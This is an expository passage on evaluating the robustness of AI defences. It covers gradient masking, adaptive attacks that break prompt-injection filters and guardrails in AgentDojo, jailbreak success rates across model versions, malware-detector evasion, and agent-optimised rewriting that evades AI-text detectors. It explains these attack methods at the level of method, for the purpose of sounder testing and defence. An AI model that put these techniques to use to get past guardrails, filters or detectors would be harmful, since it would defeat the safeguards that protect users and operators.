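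AttackBench's optimality score compares the change an attack needs on each image with the smallest change that any of the attacks found. Suppose the smallest changes for four images are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. Subtracting each from the largest, 4, gives 3, 2, 1 and 0, which add up to 6. Suppose one attack needs 2, 3, 4 and more than 4 units on the same images. Subtracting the first three from 4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the last image counts as 0, so the total is 3. The attack's optimality is 3/6, or 50%.

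On CIFAR-10, the original implementation of the APGD attack scored 90.9% when the limit was on the sum of all changes (the L1 distance). The version in ART, a widely used library, scored 26%. By default, it restarted the search from five random points instead of one, so it used up its passes before it could look for smaller changes. It might have done much better with more passes. It still fooled the model on 98.8% of the images when the changes could be any size, so reporting only that success rate would have hidden the problem.

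An attack's original code can perform worse than another library's version. On ImageNet, with an L∞ limit, the original implementation of APGD scored 39.1%, while AdvLib's scored 97%. The two used different losses by default. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to check an implementation before they rely on it. One way is to run it first on a model with known weaknesses and compare the results. AttackBench covers only image classifiers, so it doesn't show how common these problems are in tools for testing malware scanners or network detectors.

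### What a run of failures proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a detector and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 straight failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, if all n attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n.

That limit may still be too high if attackers can keep trying. At a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

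| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers wrote 30 versions of each of ten ideas, and versions of the same idea always succeed or fail together, they have made only ten independent attempts, and the upper limit is 26%. The limit also applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as those in the test, so it does not cover an attacker who has an idea the testers did not try, or who uses each answer to improve the next attempt.

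Measuring the false alarm rate takes a large sample too. If a filter blocks none of 3,000 harmless messages, its false positive rate could still be 0.1%. On a service that handles a million harmless messages a day, that would be 1,000 false alarms daily.

### When the scoring is wrong

Chouldechova's team showed that a judge's errors can distort comparisons between systems. Rando and colleagues describe specific problems with using a language model as the judge. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack may also fool both the model and the judge, so that a successful attack is scored as a failure.

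A defence can also look perfect because it uses the same judge as the test. Suppose 100 attacks produce harmful answers and the judge recognises 80 of them. A developer adds that judge as an output filter, which blocks those 80. When the tester uses the same judge to score the remaining 20, it labels them all harmless. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but 20% of the harmful answers still reach the attacker. It would help to use a different judge or have people read a sample of the answers that the judge called harmless. Where possible, the tester should check for a definite event, such as whether an assistant sent a private file.

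Even when the judge is right about every answer, a tester can credit the wrong part of the system for a refusal. A guardrail, which is an input filter, may block a harmful request, or the main model may refuse it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) could count the two kinds of refusal separately because a guardrail returns a fixed message when it blocks a request. They tested one text-only guardrail with two models, using 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and disguise.

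| What the guardrail read | Guardrail's share of all refusals |
|---|---|
| A placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 41–45% |
| The original request without the disguise | 99% |

The case in the last row can't happen in normal use, because the tester supplied the guardrail with information that a real attacker would have hidden. Zhang and colleagues found that some published test software makes this mistake easy, because it stores the original request beside the disguised one.

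These shares show which part of the system produced each refusal, but a tester has to run the same attacks without the guardrail to learn what the model would have done on its own. On one model, attacks with disguised requests succeeded 57% of the time without the guardrail and 48% with it. When the guardrail received the undisguised requests instead, the rate fell to 1%. Across all four combinations, the guardrail reduced attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points in the realistic test, where it received the disguised requests. The unrealistic test, where it received the undisguised ones, overstated that reduction as 38 to 59 points.

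The same comparison should include harmless requests. In tests of another type of defence on Google's Gemini models, the setup with the best safety score refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests.

### Official and industry schemes

Public schemes can help with parts of this procedure, but most don't test how well a detector withstands an attacker who adapts to it. NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, names attackers' goals, levels of access and methods. A defender can use it to write a threat model, but it isn't a product test. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues attack techniques against AI systems. According to Talluri, version 5.3.0 includes case studies of malicious agents and of compromised servers that connect language models to tools. ATLAS is a good source of known attacks to replay or build on.

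In MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations of security products, the evaluators imitate the documented behaviour of known hacking groups and publish what each product detected. This is more realistic than testing isolated files, but the evaluators follow a prepared scenario and don't keep changing the attack until a particular product misses it.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body, sets rules for how laboratories run and disclose product tests. These rules make the tests fairer and easier to check, but a laboratory can follow them using malware that nobody has modified to evade the products. Microsoft's 2020 evasion competition came closer to testing detectors against such modified malware, since attackers could revise their files after each response from the detectors.

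## Why do tested defences fail against attackers who adapt?

Many defences do well in their developers' tests and then fail when somebody designs an attack for them. The defence usually hasn't changed between the two, so the inputs that fool it existed from the start and the developers' tests missed them.

### A score shaped like a staircase

Suppose a learned filter blocks messages that score 3 or more, and a harmful message scores 3.4. The attacker can raise one of the message's features by up to 1, and the score falls by as much as the feature rises. A gradient attack follows that slope, and the message gets through once the feature has risen by more than 0.4.

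Now suppose the filter's owner rounds every score down to a whole number. The message scores 3 until the feature has risen by 0.4, and 2 after that. The filter still makes the same decision on every message, because a score is at least 3 exactly when its rounded value is at least 3. But the graph of the score is now a staircase with zero slope on every step. With no slope to follow, a gradient attack leaves the message unchanged and fails. The tester records a 0% attack success rate, even though the filter is as easy to fool as before. An attacker who raised the feature by a random amount between 0 and 1 would get through 60% of the time.

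This is an example of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use "obfuscated gradients" to mean masking that results from a defence's design, whether or not its designers intended it. They found three ways this happens and developed attack techniques to overcome each.

| What hides the slope | Example | How the attacker gets around it |
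|---|---|---|
| Steps or numerical errors | The rounded score | Run the model with the rounding, but compute the slope as if there were none |
| Randomness | A filter that ignores a random half of the words each time | Average the slope over many runs |
| Very long computations | A clean-up step that the model repeats 50 times, halving the slope each time | Search only among inputs that the clean-up leaves unchanged, so the attack can skip it |

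The method for rounding gives slightly wrong slopes, so an attack may need more steps, but the slopes are still accurate enough to follow.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients, all of which are among the general checks for a faulty attack. The staircase shows most of them. Allowing larger or even unlimited changes doesn't help the gradient attack, because it never moves, while random changes and black-box attacks succeed because they don't need a slope. If the score has small bumps, one large step may work better than many small ones, which can get stuck in a dip. A defence can mask its gradients without showing all of these signs.

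### Image defences from 2017 to 2020

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting manipulated images, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. The next year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. The defences' developers claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients.

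The team broke six of those seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set for attackers. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of them, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the last. The defences were tested on different image sets, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The figures also exclude adversarial training, which some of the developers had proposed adding to their defences.

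The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by about 8/255. RobustBench now lists 44.04% for their method, so several years of stronger attacks have lowered the figure by only about three points.

Researchers changed how they tested defences after this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences whose developers tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose 13 recent defences that illustrated different ideas, got around all of them, and found that most added no robustness.

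The attacks that broke these defences needed no new techniques and were simpler than those the developers had tried. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Many defences had several parts, but attacking the one or two that mattered was enough. When a gradient was hard to follow, the attackers sometimes switched to a search that used only the model's scores or labels.

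One of the 13 defences, k-winners-take-all, was designed to hide its gradients. Each layer of the network keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient at any point is useless for guiding an attack.

Several developers combined their defence with adversarial training, expecting the combination to be stronger than either part. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If a defence makes the attack used in training fail, the model trains on inputs that are barely misleading and doesn't learn to resist more misleading ones.

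### Attacks with the wrong goal

Even a perfect search can miss a weakness if it has the wrong goal. Suppose a message must score below 3 on each of two detectors to get through, and a tester's attack tries to minimize the sum of the two scores. By that measure, a message that scores 0 and 3.5 (sum 3.5) is better than one that scores 2.9 and 2.9 (sum 5.8). But only the second message gets through, because 3.5 is above the limit. More computation wouldn't help. The tester has to change the goal, for example to minimizing the larger of the two scores. Tramèr and colleagues found this kind of error in several of the original evaluations.

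According to *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, by Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), AutoAttack has the same problem with a newer type of defence, which gives the network a dummy label for every real one. The network learns to label ordinary pictures of cats "cat" and manipulated ones "dummy cat", and the system reports both as "cat". AutoAttack tries to make any other label score higher than "cat". The easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", which the system still reports as "cat".

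DAWA lowers the scores of "cat" and "dummy cat" together, concentrating on whichever is higher, so that a different real label, such as "dog", gets the highest score. On CIFAR-10, with the usual limit of 8/255, one of these defences had 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack and 29.52% under DAWA. DAWA took 1,000 steps and AutoAttack took 4,900, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. Yu and colleagues tested two other versions of the defence, whose accuracy fell by about 10 and 26 points.

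With the corrected goal, a defence that had seemed far better than Mądry's original method scored below that method's 44.04%, though the older figure is for a larger network. A leaderboard that relied on AutoAttack alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of language-model defences mostly went back to fixed tests, replaying known jailbreaks or prompt injections, or running a general-purpose search with a small budget. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 of these defences with adaptive methods. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

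The attacks shared one loop, which proposes some text, scores the result, keeps the best attempts and tries again. The team ran it in four ways:

- Gradient search estimates which replacement words would help most. The team found this unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model gets a reward for successful text and gradually learns to write more of it. It also read the part of each paper that explained the defence.
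- In evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries for each task.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The team chose the methods it thought would suit each defence, so it didn't test any defence with all four. It checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring program.

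Seven of the defences against prompt injection can be used with any language model. The table shows their results with Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an assistant uses email, calendars and other tools. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is the evolutionary search.

| Defence | Method | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
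|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off outside text from the user's request | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a harmless task and compares its actions | 58% | 0% | 89% |
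| PIGuard | Filter | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard was the most resistant, and its attack success rate was lower still with three other models, at 49% to 64%. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. Some of its resistance may come from removing text that the assistant needed, along with any malicious instructions in it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would stay even this robust if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

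The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign is a language model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate in AgentDojo, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two other trained defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against RPO, which adds protective text to each request, reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time and gradient search 96%. Data Sentinel checks whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret word, but the attacker could still make the model do a different task about as accurately as without the defence.

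The training run against Data Sentinel also shows that a short test can make a defence look stronger than it is. At first the defence stopped every attack. Partway through, the attacking model found a few texts that partly worked, and it then improved quickly.

The fixed attack can have a low success rate for reasons unrelated to the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, it never succeeded, even with no defence, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. Any filter added to that model could have scored perfectly on the fixed test.

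### People compared with automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while for every combination at least one person succeeded.

That comparison favours the people, because many people attempted each combination while the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29 combinations, the best succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. A skilled person and an automated search were therefore roughly equal, but the whole group did much better than either. Running the search several times from different starting points might narrow the gap.

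The success rate per submission was usually far below 100%. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. MELON stopped most attempts, but at a 0.4% success rate, 500 independent submissions would still have about an 87% chance of at least one success. In another task, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter probably didn't help the attackers, but participants differed in skill and in how much effort they put into each task, so these rates are a poor way to compare defences.

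The participants didn't know which defences they faced, or whether they faced any, so inside information is a less likely explanation for their success.

### Smaller budgets, lower scores

Later tests with weaker attackers found lower success rates against some of the same defences. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six adaptive attacks in AgentDojo on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Fixed attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Averaged over all the defences in the study, the highest attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%.

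Part of that rise may come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues used 420 cases for the fixed attacks but only 40 for the adaptive ones, to save computation, and they picked the 40 from cases where the model was vulnerable. The models and cases also differ from those of Nasr and colleagues, so the gap between 50% and 96% doesn't measure the difference between the attacks. But the gap does show that an adaptive score, like any other measured success rate, is only a lower bound, so a tester who saw only the 50% result would have underestimated how badly these defences can fail.

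*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an automated benchmark with a deliberately limited attacker. A language model writes new injections, and its only feedback is how many times each one succeeded. It gets no information about which defence is running and has six rounds for each target. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, the fixed attack never succeeded, while AutoDojo's attack succeeded 28.0% of the time. Doubling the rounds to 12 raised this to 30.8%.

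AutoDojo sometimes succeeds less often than the fixed attack, mostly where the defence is weak. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded 58.6% of the time and AutoDojo 52.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash with Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded 54.5% of the time and AutoDojo 36.2%. The fixed attack is a blunt command, which works well if nothing stops it, while AutoDojo writes subtler text that the assistant is less likely to act on.

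Ma and colleagues could have prevented these results by letting AutoDojo return the fixed text whenever it worked better, but they required new text to measure what adaptation adds. A real attacker would use whichever text worked, so a defender should take the higher of the two scores for each target and treat it as a minimum.

More information doesn't always make an automated attacker stronger, either. When Ma and colleagues gave the attacking model PIGuard's internal scores and the reason each attempt had failed, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model wrote text mainly to get past the filter, and the assistant then ignored that text. This is another attack aimed at the wrong goal, so even a test that gives the attacker full knowledge can underestimate a defence's weaknesses if the attacker uses that knowledge poorly.

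### How strong should the assumed attacker be?

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have plenty of computation and can learn how the defence works. Ma and colleagues object that such tests show whether a defence can be broken in principle, not how much risk it leaves in practice. For example, somebody who plants text in a hotel review usually can't see the assistant's reasoning or the filter's scores. elShehaby and Matrawy raise a similar objection to research on network detectors. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine image defences against black-box attackers of different strengths, to see whether methods that fail against a fully informed attacker might still be useful against a weaker one.

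The objection is right that a 96% success rate for a well-equipped research team doesn't predict that 96% of real attacks will succeed. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, and a company may reasonably buy one for that purpose.

They reply that they wanted to find out whether the defences work, not how much effort it takes to break them. They don't rule out security that depends on how much computation an attack needs. Encryption relies on this, but breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has, while a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of processors offers no comparable protection.

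The attacks also needed far fewer queries than the team allowed. Successful searches against the seven defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 14 to 46 queries to reach their first success, depending on the defence. Against MELON on another model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) records an attack on a published image defence that took two and a half hours from first reading the code, a typical time for the 2020 attacks.

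An attacker can also spread the cost of an attack over many victims. Suppose it costs $2,000 to find an injection that works, and each successful use earns $50. Attacking one person would lose money, but if the same text works on 1,000 users of the same assistant, the cost falls to $2 per victim. A test that limits the attacker's budget to what one victim is worth would miss this attack.

Secrecy is a weak basis for a security claim because the defender can't control how long it lasts. A former employee may describe the filter, or the company may switch to a product whose code is public. A small, replaceable secret avoids this problem, and so does a query limit that the defender enforces. However, 46 queries spread over several accounts might go unnoticed.

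A developer who claims that a defence is secure should therefore test it against an informed attacker with a large budget. An operator who wants to estimate next month's losses also needs a test with realistic limits. The lower rate of successful attacks in that limited test does not support the developer's claim that the defence is secure.

### What a failed attack establishes

A failed adaptive attack doesn't rule out that another would succeed, but it does show that particular attackers, with a known budget and known access, looked for a way through and didn't find one. That is evidence for the defence only if the same attack breaks the unprotected system, and the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini did not break the unprotected model.

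Who runs the tests also matters. RETA, a defence proposed by He and colleagues, trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. They report that each of six adaptive attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. This is a promising result from a better test than most developers run. But the developers of nearly all the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also run adaptive attacks, so RETA needs tests by people who want to break it.

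An attack's failure is more convincing evidence for a defence when the defence's design explains it. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because the assistant in these systems makes its plan before it reads any outside text, so most of the injections in their test could not have changed the plan. In AutoDojo, CaMeL kept attack success at or below 1.8% on all five models, though on GPT-4o-mini it reduced ordinary task completion from 66.7% to 26.3%. ROPE, which blocks an action if a sensitive detail such as a payee comes from outside text, held attack success to 4.4% on GPT-4o-mini and lowered ordinary performance by only about 7 points. Some of AutoDojo's developers also built ROPE, so that result also needs independent confirmation.

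Among image defences, adversarial training has the longest record of surviving adaptive attacks. Mądry's method was public throughout and attackers had every incentive to break it, yet its measured accuracy hardly changed. But that record covers only small changes to each pixel. Athalye and colleagues point out that a model trained this way gains little robustness when the size of an attacker's changes is measured differently.

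## Why does a robustness result from one setting fail in another?

A robustness result describes one combination of model, data, permitted changes, attacker and metric. Adversarial training, for example, has a good record only against small changes to each pixel. Suppose a test shows that the toy mail filter still blocks 90% of spam after a spammer adds up to 20 words. That figure may not hold if the spammer misspells words instead, if the company retrains the filter, if next year's scams use different vocabulary, or if the company raises the threshold to reduce false alarms.

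### A different attack

Defenders who train a model against one attack usually hope that it will also withstand others. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* on AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to be retrained regularly as malware changes. AdvDA turns each file into an image and classifies it with a ResNet-18 network.

PGD and MalGuise were very different attacks. PGD had full access to the model and slightly changed every pixel of the image. MalGuise had access only to the detector's score and edited the program itself. It rerouted some of the program's internal calls through added code that does nothing useful, so the program behaved as before. It could enlarge a file by at most 5%.

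The team then trained versions of AdvDA on inputs altered by one attack or the other. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, averaged over five months and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. The last column shows how much unaltered malware each version caught.

| Training | PGD succeeded (limit 8/255) | MalGuise succeeded | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
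| PGD, limit 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, limit 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise, older and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training the detector against PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise. MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against the six versions trained this way, compared with 12.9% against the ordinary detector. These differences mean little because the rates varied so much from month to month. Training against MalGuise gave no protection against PGD.

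Li and colleagues attribute this to PGD spreading tiny changes over the whole image, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. A model can learn to ignore one pattern without learning anything about the other. They suggest, but have not tested, running two detectors, each trained against one attack, and blocking a file if either flags it. An attacker would then have to evade both, but the pair would probably raise more false alarms.

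The study also shows how much an attack's success depends on the model. MalGuise succeeded only 12.9% of the time against ordinary AdvDA, but more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a network that reads a file's raw bytes. Li and colleagues think ResNet-18 tends to overlook small local changes. However, they ran MalGuise with its original settings and didn't adapt it to an image-based detector, so a version designed for AdvDA might do better.

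The PGD figures in the table come from a feature-space attack, so they don't show that anyone could build the corresponding programs. The success rates cover only malware that all nine versions in the study caught before any manipulation. This makes the comparison between versions fair, but it hides that the last version, which has the lowest MalGuise success rate, misses more than two-thirds of unaltered malware. Multiplying each version's detection rate on unaltered malware by the share of attacks that failed suggests that the last version would catch about 30% of malware altered by MalGuise, compared with 61% for the ordinary detector and 66% for the version trained only on recent malware. These estimates are probably too high, because the files that all nine versions caught were the easiest to detect.

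### A larger change or another measure of size

Robustness can fail when the same attack is allowed to make larger changes. The version of AdvDA trained against PGD with a limit of 2/255 missed 3.2% of attacks at that limit and 75.9% at 8/255. Li and colleagues conclude that a defender has to train against changes at least as strong as the attacker will make. But the version trained at 8/255 caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware, so training against stronger changes substantially reduced detection when nobody was attacking.

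Changing how the test measures the size of a change can have a similar effect. RobustBench uses an L∞ limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5 for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. If an attacker moves every value in such an image by 8/255, the L2 distance is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. If the attacker instead moves a single value by 0.5, the change is within the L2 limit but about 16 times the L∞ limit. A model trained under one limit may therefore not have been trained on changes that only the other allows.

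Training against several kinds of change at once helps, but it can leave a model less robust to each kind than training against that kind alone. Tramèr and Boneh reported this in 2019 from experiments on images. They also showed that, in a simple statistical model, robustness to one kind of change can conflict with robustness to another.

Tests of written rules have the same limitation. Suricata and Snort correctly handled nearly every overlap between two pieces of data but misread many arrangements of three pieces.

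### A new version of the model

Customers often assume that a new version of a model is at least as robust as the old one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares three Anthropic language models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco heads the security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, and the laboratory develops HackAgent, the software that ran the attacks. The test therefore comes from outside Anthropic, but the laboratory has an interest in showing that its tool works.

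All three models were tested with two attacks on the same 7,826 harmful requests. In the search attack, another language model wrote several versions of a request and used the replies to pick the most promising ones and refine them. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model reworded the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without access to the replies. An attempt succeeded if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful.

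| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks, all attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Search, attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

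Fable 5.1 is three times as vulnerable as the model it replaced by the combined figures, which also reflect how often each model returned any text. The models differed greatly in this, and an empty reply can't be harmful. If one model replies to 900 of 1,000 attempts and another to 500, and 10% of each model's replies are harmful, their attack success rates are 9% and 5%.

When only attempts that got a reply are counted, the rates for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under the search attack are almost equal, at about 10%, but the large differences under persuasion remain. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasive wording.

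The adjusted figures also have a weakness, because each model replied to a different set of attempts. Fable 5 may not have replied to the requests that were most likely to produce harmful answers, which would be a useful defence. The unadjusted rates are the better measure for an operator who wants to know how much harmful text gets out. To find out whether Fable 5 recognises attacks better or just replies less often, a tester would also have to measure how often it fails to answer harmless requests.

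The comparison between the two Fable models has a bigger problem, which is that both the target and the attacker changed. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the others and used a newer attacking model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have improved both attacks about equally, but the gap between the two models was much larger for persuasion. This argument is not conclusive because the persuasion attack depends entirely on how well the attacking model writes. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this. The evidence that Fable 5.1 is less robust is therefore suggestive, and the size of the difference is uncertain.

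The ranking also depends partly on how many of the five judges must agree. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two judges were enough. People have not checked a large sample of the answers.

Averaging the two attacks' success rates makes the models look safer than they would be against an attacker who tried both. The 5.76% for Opus 4.8 is the average of 8.52% and 3.00%, but at least one attack must have succeeded on 8.5% to 11.5% of the requests, depending on how many requests both attacks succeeded on. For Fable 5.1, the range is 8.8% to 16.4%.

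An update can also make a model more robust in one area and less robust in another. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the search attack's success rate on requests about child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while the success rate of persuasion on requests about crime and economic harm rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide for an operator whose users or attackers focus mostly on one subject.

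### Later data and a different mix

A detector can get worse even if nobody changes it or designs an attack against it, because the inputs it receives change over time. This is called concept drift. For example, criminals write new malware, companies release new software, and people start writing about new subjects.

Researchers can hide this problem by mixing files from several years and dividing them at random into training and test sets. The detector then learns from December's malware before the test asks it to recognise June's, which no real detector can do. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues addressed such errors in *TESSERACT* (2019), a framework for testing malware detectors. It has three main rules:

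- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Harmful and harmless files in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise, a detector could score well by learning to tell old files from new ones.
- The test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

The third rule matters because of the base-rate problem. If malware is more common in the test set than in daily use, a larger share of the detector's alarms will be correct in the test.

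Li and colleagues trained AdvDA on malware from March to May 2024 and 500 labelled files from a later month, then tested it on files from the month after that. In each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before. Even with monthly retraining, ordinary AdvDA caught an average of 70.3% of the next month's unaltered malware.

MalGuise's success rate against ordinary AdvDA also varied from month to month, averaging 12.9% with a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points. A test in a single month could have made the detector look very robust or fairly weak. The harmless files in the study had no dates, so the test doesn't show whether new harmless software would have caused more false alarms.

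Harmless inputs drift over time, as research on AI-text detectors shows. These detectors classify a text as written by a person or by a language model. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained one on summaries of scientific papers from 2010 and AI-written versions of them. Its false positive rate rose from 14.1% on human-written sentences from 2010 to 26.6% on those from 2020, although no one was trying to mislead it.

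Ren and colleagues also tested a popular method for estimating how much of a collection of texts is AI-written. When trained on 2010 data, the method attributed 2.3% of human-written sentences from 2010 to AI, and 15.1% of those from 2020. The team had to use old texts because nobody can be sure that a person wrote a text published after 2022. For the same reason, developers find it hard to collect up-to-date human writing for training.

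New language models also cause drift. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram, a commercial detector, identified only 34% of the model's summaries as AI-written or AI-assisted. Pangram had been almost perfect on older models, and it improved considerably after an update in May. Pangram's maker reported at the time that it detected 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues can't fully explain the difference, but they suggest that their texts may have differed in length or style from the company's.

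### One text detector, three results

Pangram has also produced very different results on disguised text. The table compares three independent tests, including one by Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago (*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, 2025) and one by Epoch AI, a research organisation.

| Test | Kinds of text | Disguise | Share of AI text that Pangram caught |
|---|---|---|---|
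| Jabarian and Imas | Reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés | StealthGPT, a rewriting tool, at its default settings | 95–100%, depending on the kind of text and the model that wrote it |
| Epoch AI | Blogs, fiction and scientific writing | A request to imitate a particular author | 90% overall, 75% for scientific writing |
| Ren and colleagues | Scientific summaries | Rewriting instructions optimised against Pangram | 27% |

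The most important difference between the two studies is probably how they disguised the AI-written text. Jabarian and Imas used a general rewriting tool that had not adapted to the detector's output, though it still fooled a rival detector, GPTZero, which missed between 26% and 77% of the rewritten text. Ren and colleagues used an AI agent that wrote rewriting instructions, checked how Pangram classified the results and revised the instructions until the text reliably evaded detection. Without this optimised disguise, Pangram caught 96% of the AI-written summaries. Prompt-injection defences likewise scored well against fixed attacks and badly against adaptive ones.

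Subject matter also explains some of the gap. Epoch AI gave language models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, without using any detector's output. Pangram missed 1% of the imitations of fiction, 4% of the imitations of blogs and 25% of the imitations of scientific writing. It missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages written by one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jabarian and Imas included no scientific writing, so their result would have been a poor guide for a scientific journal even without a deliberate attack.

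The three tests also used different versions of Pangram and counted its answers differently. Jabarian and Imas used a version from May 2025, while the other two tests used versions from 2026. Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would have lowered Pangram's overall miss rate on the imitations from 10% to 6%. Ren and colleagues gave half credit for a verdict of "AI-assisted".

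In *DAMAGE*, Pangram's developers Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) trained a language model to fool their own detector and found that the detector remained robust. Ren and colleagues subsequently evaded a later version using a different method. The findings are compatible, but the successful attack is better evidence about whether a determined person could evade the detector on scientific summaries.

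Some misses are deliberate. Pangram says it has internal models that catch disguised text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they wrongly flag more human writing. That is a sensible choice for a teacher deciding whether to accuse a student. A company that filters spam reviews might accept more false flags to catch more disguised text, so the teacher and the company could choose different detectors based on the same test results.

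### Is 93% better than 27%?

Ren and colleagues compared Pangram's detection rate of 27.0% with a rate of 93.3% for a method that adapts to the texts it receives. An article by Zewe for MIT News called the second figure 93% accuracy, but detection rates don't account for false alarms.

The method, called test-time adaptation, relies on the tendency of texts with the same disguise to resemble each other, even if each one looks human on its own. For example, if 300 of the 1,000 manuscripts a publisher receives share an unusual sentence rhythm that is absent from a collection of known human writing, those 300 stand out as a group, although no single manuscript would prove much.

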